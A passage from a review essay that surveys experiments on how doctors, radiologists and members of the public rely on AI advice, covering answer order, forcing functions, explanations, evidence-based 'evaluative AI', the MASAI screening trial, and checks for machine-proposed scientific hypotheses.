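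When the AI is usually right, seeing its response first can help. Everett and colleagues gave 70 doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's response first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's response first scored 8.9 points higher (plausible range 1 to 16). The AI alone averaged 87%, so following it was unlikely to lower doctors' scores much.

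*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) shows both effects in one experiment. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 kinds of abnormality in 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's findings from the start, and eight saw them only after giving provisional answers.

| | AI shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an abnormality that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
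| Accuracy overall (AI alone: 94%) | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the clearest kinds of finding, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on the clearest kinds of finding, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

These differences are small, and most are uncertain because the study had only 19 participants. Radiologists took about 190 seconds per image whether or not they answered first. But those who answered first found the AI less useful, and they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it, which is when a colleague would help most.

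Recording an answer seems to work mainly by making people less likely to change it, which preserves their mistakes as well as their good judgements. The eight radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, or 5% of those that differed from the AI's.

An expert's answer can also sway a language model. In a sample of 58 cases from their trial, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3% when the AI had. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* reports tests of 21 configurations of eight models, all told to do their own analysis. When the clinician's list lacked the right diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average than when they worked alone. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an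 old model, and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Software can avoid the problem by generating the AI's answer before the model sees the doctor's.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which a person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If not, a second person decides without seeing the AI's advice. In simulations using over 41,000 decisions from ten existing datasets, this method beat showing the advice to one person in all ten, by about 4.5 points overall. When the AI correctly contradicted the first person, people shown its advice adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas the second person reached the correct answer 71% of the time. The second person was worse at rejecting the AI's errors (47% against 80%), but those cases were less common than the ones where the AI was right.

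This design needs a second person for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. A fairer comparison would give the people who see the advice the same extra working hours.

### Prompts that force deliberation

Cognitive forcing functions are features that interrupt quick decisions so that people think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 members of the public, who had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a picture of a meal and replace it. One version hid the AI's suggestion behind a button, one had people answer first, and one made them wait 30 seconds. The simulated AI made an error on a quarter of the questions.

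| Finding the right ingredient | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The prompts more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong (a standardised effect of 0.66), but people would still have done much better on those questions without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. By a rough calculation from the averages, the prompts lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right, which fits the results for answering first.

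Buçinca and colleagues also report that people disliked the designs that worked best, but the evidence for this is mixed. People rated the prompts as significantly more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), but their lower ratings for trust and preference could be due to chance. There is clearer evidence that people who liked and trusted a system more did worse when it was wrong, so developers who choose a design by user satisfaction may choose a bad one.

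People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more from the prompts, at least on the full task of choosing both the ingredient to replace and its replacement. Scientists may enjoy hard thinking more than most people do, but they are also busy, and a prompt that appears a hundred times a day is easy to click through without thinking.

### Explanations and the cost of checking them

An explanation is most useful when checking it takes less work than doing the task. Working out by hand whether 8,051 is prime is tedious, but anyone told that it equals 83 × 97 can check that in a minute. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) found that explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard. Over-reliance rose when the explanations were hard to understand and fell when people could earn a bonus for doing well. They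 conclude that people over-rely on AI partly because they decide that checking isn't worth the effort.

Explanations that people can't check tend to make them follow the AI more often. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, adding a language model's explanation changed the public's results.

| Change in accuracy after seeing the AI | Prediction and confidence only | With a language model's explanation |
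|---|---|---|
| AI right (10 of 12 images) | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
| AI wrong (2 of 12 images) | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |
| All images | +4.8 points | +7.7 points |

The explanation still helped overall, because the AI was usually right. The doctors resisted its errors better. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes Xu's view that experts can check an explanation against what they already know. That is plausible, but the doctors also had a much harder task. Without AI, the first diagnosis they named was right only 11.5% of the time, so a wrong suggestion could not lower their accuracy much.

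There is even less to check when people judge untested ideas. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025) studied people screening proposals with an AI's recommendations. On subjective criteria, they followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons in prose, and the effect was as large for experts as for others.

Links to evidence are usually easier to check than an argument. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 people checked factual claims with an AI's help, and 64% of them opened both evidence documents for every claim. They still followed the AI in 36% of cases where it was wrong. This result and the trial by Chanda and colleagues suggest that a source that seems to support an error can make it more convincing.

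### Evidence for and against several hypotheses

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes replacing systems that recommend and defend one answer with "evaluative AI", which shows the evidence for and against each option and lets the person decide. Scientists compare explanations in a similar way, so this approach would be very useful for judging hypotheses if it worked.

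The results so far are mixed. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words. People who explored evidence without a recommendation were about as accurate as those who received one, but took 48.5 seconds per puzzle instead of 28.9. The difference lay in how much evidence they required before saying yes. Signal detection theory measures this with the criterion

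c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

where z converts a rate into standard deviations, and a higher c means that someone needs more evidence. A recommendation with an explanation lowered c by 0.34 compared with no AI, while evidence alone lowered it by an insignificant 0.09.

Benk and Miller treat the lower threshold as a hidden bias, but people in the experiment started out very reluctant to say yes, with c at about 1.16, where zero is neutral. If c dropped by 0.34, someone of moderate ability (a sensitivity of 1.5) would find 47 of 100 real themes instead of 34, and accept 6 of 100 false ones instead of 3. That is worse if saying yes means sending somebody to prison, but probably better if it only means running a cheap test on a compound.

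In an emergency, experts may need a recommendation as well as evidence. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI decision support for teams treating severely injured children. Information with a recommendation improved decisions compared with no AI. Information alone did not significantly improve them, but the difference between the two forms of support was not significant either.

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports the most favourable result, from a study in which 302 members of the public judged whether each house's price was low, medium or high.

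| | Recommendation and explanation | Evidence for every option |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (error in stated probabilities; lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Time for 12 houses | 17.9 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The model was deliberately wrong about half of the houses, which favours any method that makes people follow the model less. Evidence also failed to help when the machine's selection was misleading. All the evidence for one high-priced house pointed to a medium price, and in a follow-up where people explained their choices, everyone who saw it chose medium. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no significant improvement, and people made little use of the evidence.

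### Dividing the cases

Another approach is to save experts' attention for the cases that need it. The largest test is the MASAI trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that an AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

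*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
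| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and the trial gives good evidence that this reduction did not cause many more missed cancers. It doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the true change could plausibly be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

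The figures also imply that screening found roughly 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, although the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). A later screening would presumably have found many of the extra cancers, and some might never have caused harm.

MASAI tested the risk scores and the marks together, so it can't show which helped. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial also doesn't show that it would be safe to follow Agarwal and colleagues' suggestion of letting an AI handle some cases alone. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Agarwal's co-author Pranav Rajpurkar also proposes showing clinicians the AI's help only when they are unsure.

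### One patient subgroup under two designs

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians generally trusted a machine's worthless labels and struggled to learn from the results that the labels were wrong. The machine labelled fictitious patients as high or low responders to a new drug, but 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Each physician saw 60 patients, 30 with each label, decided whether to treat each one, and learned at once whether the patient recovered. The analysis included 105 physicians.

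For example, a doctor could treat 27 of the high responders and 12 of the low responders. In a second design, which Vinas and colleagues did not test, the doctor first writes down what the labels predict, such as that the drug will help high responders by at least 20 points more than low responders. Patients are then randomly chosen to get the drug.

| Expected results | "High responders" | "Low responders" |
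|---|---|---|
| First design: patients treated | 27 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| First design: patients who recover | 65% | 40% |
| Second design: patients treated | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Second design: recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Second design: recovery without it | 20% | 20% |

In the first design, the doctor's own choices make the labels look right. The doctor could still compare treated with untreated patients, but nothing prompts them to, and only three high responders went untreated. In the second design, the doctor has to decide before any results arrive what the labels imply and how big a difference would matter.

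By planning the test, the doctor would also learn that 60 patients are too few. The margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 44 points, and reducing it to 10 would take over 1,100 patients. The physicians are partly excused because 60 patients gave them only weak evidence against the labels. They have less excuse in a second experiment, where they failed to notice that the drug did nothing for anyone.

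### Practices for scientific proposals

Scientists can use similar methods when a machine proposes a hypothesis, though some have much better support than others.

Testing findings on data kept back for that purpose has the best evidence. It removed most of the false findings in the experiment with students exploring charts. Ludwig and Mullainathan also tested their hypotheses about mugshots on data they had kept back. When a language model is used, the test data must also be absent from its training data, which may include any dataset that was public at the time of training.

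Writing down in advance what would refute a hypothesis is standard in medical trials and increasingly common in social science. The case for doing the same with machine proposals rests mostly on that experience, since the experiments described here did not test it. Doing so can make an experiment unnecessary. For example, anyone who had asked what would refute GPT-4's reason for pairing itraconazole with atenolol might have spotted the mistake in it.

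Hiding whether an idea came from a machine prevents scientists from favouring or dismissing it for that reason. Si and colleagues hid the source to compare human and AI ideas fairly, but they did not test whether doing so leads to better choices. Hiding the source also withholds useful information, such as the system's record on similar problems. A sensible compromise is for scientists to rate the idea first, then learn its source and rate it again, the same order used in the experiments on diagnosis.

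The advice to ask the system for null hypotheses has not yet been tested. Language models almost never propose them unprompted, but a model told to do so could just put "not" into every suggestion. A better request would ask which expected effect is most likely to be absent, why people believe in it, and how small it would have to be to make no practical difference. Researchers could test this by giving half of a group of scientists a list that includes such hypotheses and comparing the experiments that the two halves choose.

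### When the machine is more accurate than the expert

One objection to these methods is that they waste time once the machine is better than the expert. Getting experts to think harder may also reduce accuracy, by making them reject more of the machine's correct answers. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalysed a melanoma study in which clinicians with AI did about 8 points better than clinicians alone but about 2 points worse than the AI alone.

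The house-price experiment shows roughly where the balance lies. Showing evidence instead of a recommendation stopped people from following 20.6% of the model's wrong predictions, but led them to reject another 6.6% of its right ones. If a is the share of predictions that are right, the change in correct answers is at most

20.6 × (1 − a) − 6.6 × a

percentage points. This assumes that everyone who stopped following a wrong prediction found the right answer, and that people would behave the same way with a better model. Even so, the gain disappears once the model is right about 76% of the time. At 95%, people would lose about 5 points.

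For routine decisions with a well-established record, the objection is largely correct. If experts can't improve on the machine's answers, it makes more sense to remove them from those cases than to slow them down. They should still judge a random sample without the machine's help, because otherwise nobody will notice if the machine gets worse or if the experts lose the skill to replace it.

The objection is much weaker for new hypotheses. Researchers know a machine's accuracy on mammograms because they followed the women for two years, but they have no comparable figure for the first hypothesis of its kind. The extra thinking also takes little time compared with the test. Researchers in the Stanford study spent an average of 103 hours carrying out one idea, so an hour writing down what would refute it would have added about 1%. When a computer can test an idea in minutes, it is usually better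 just to run the test.
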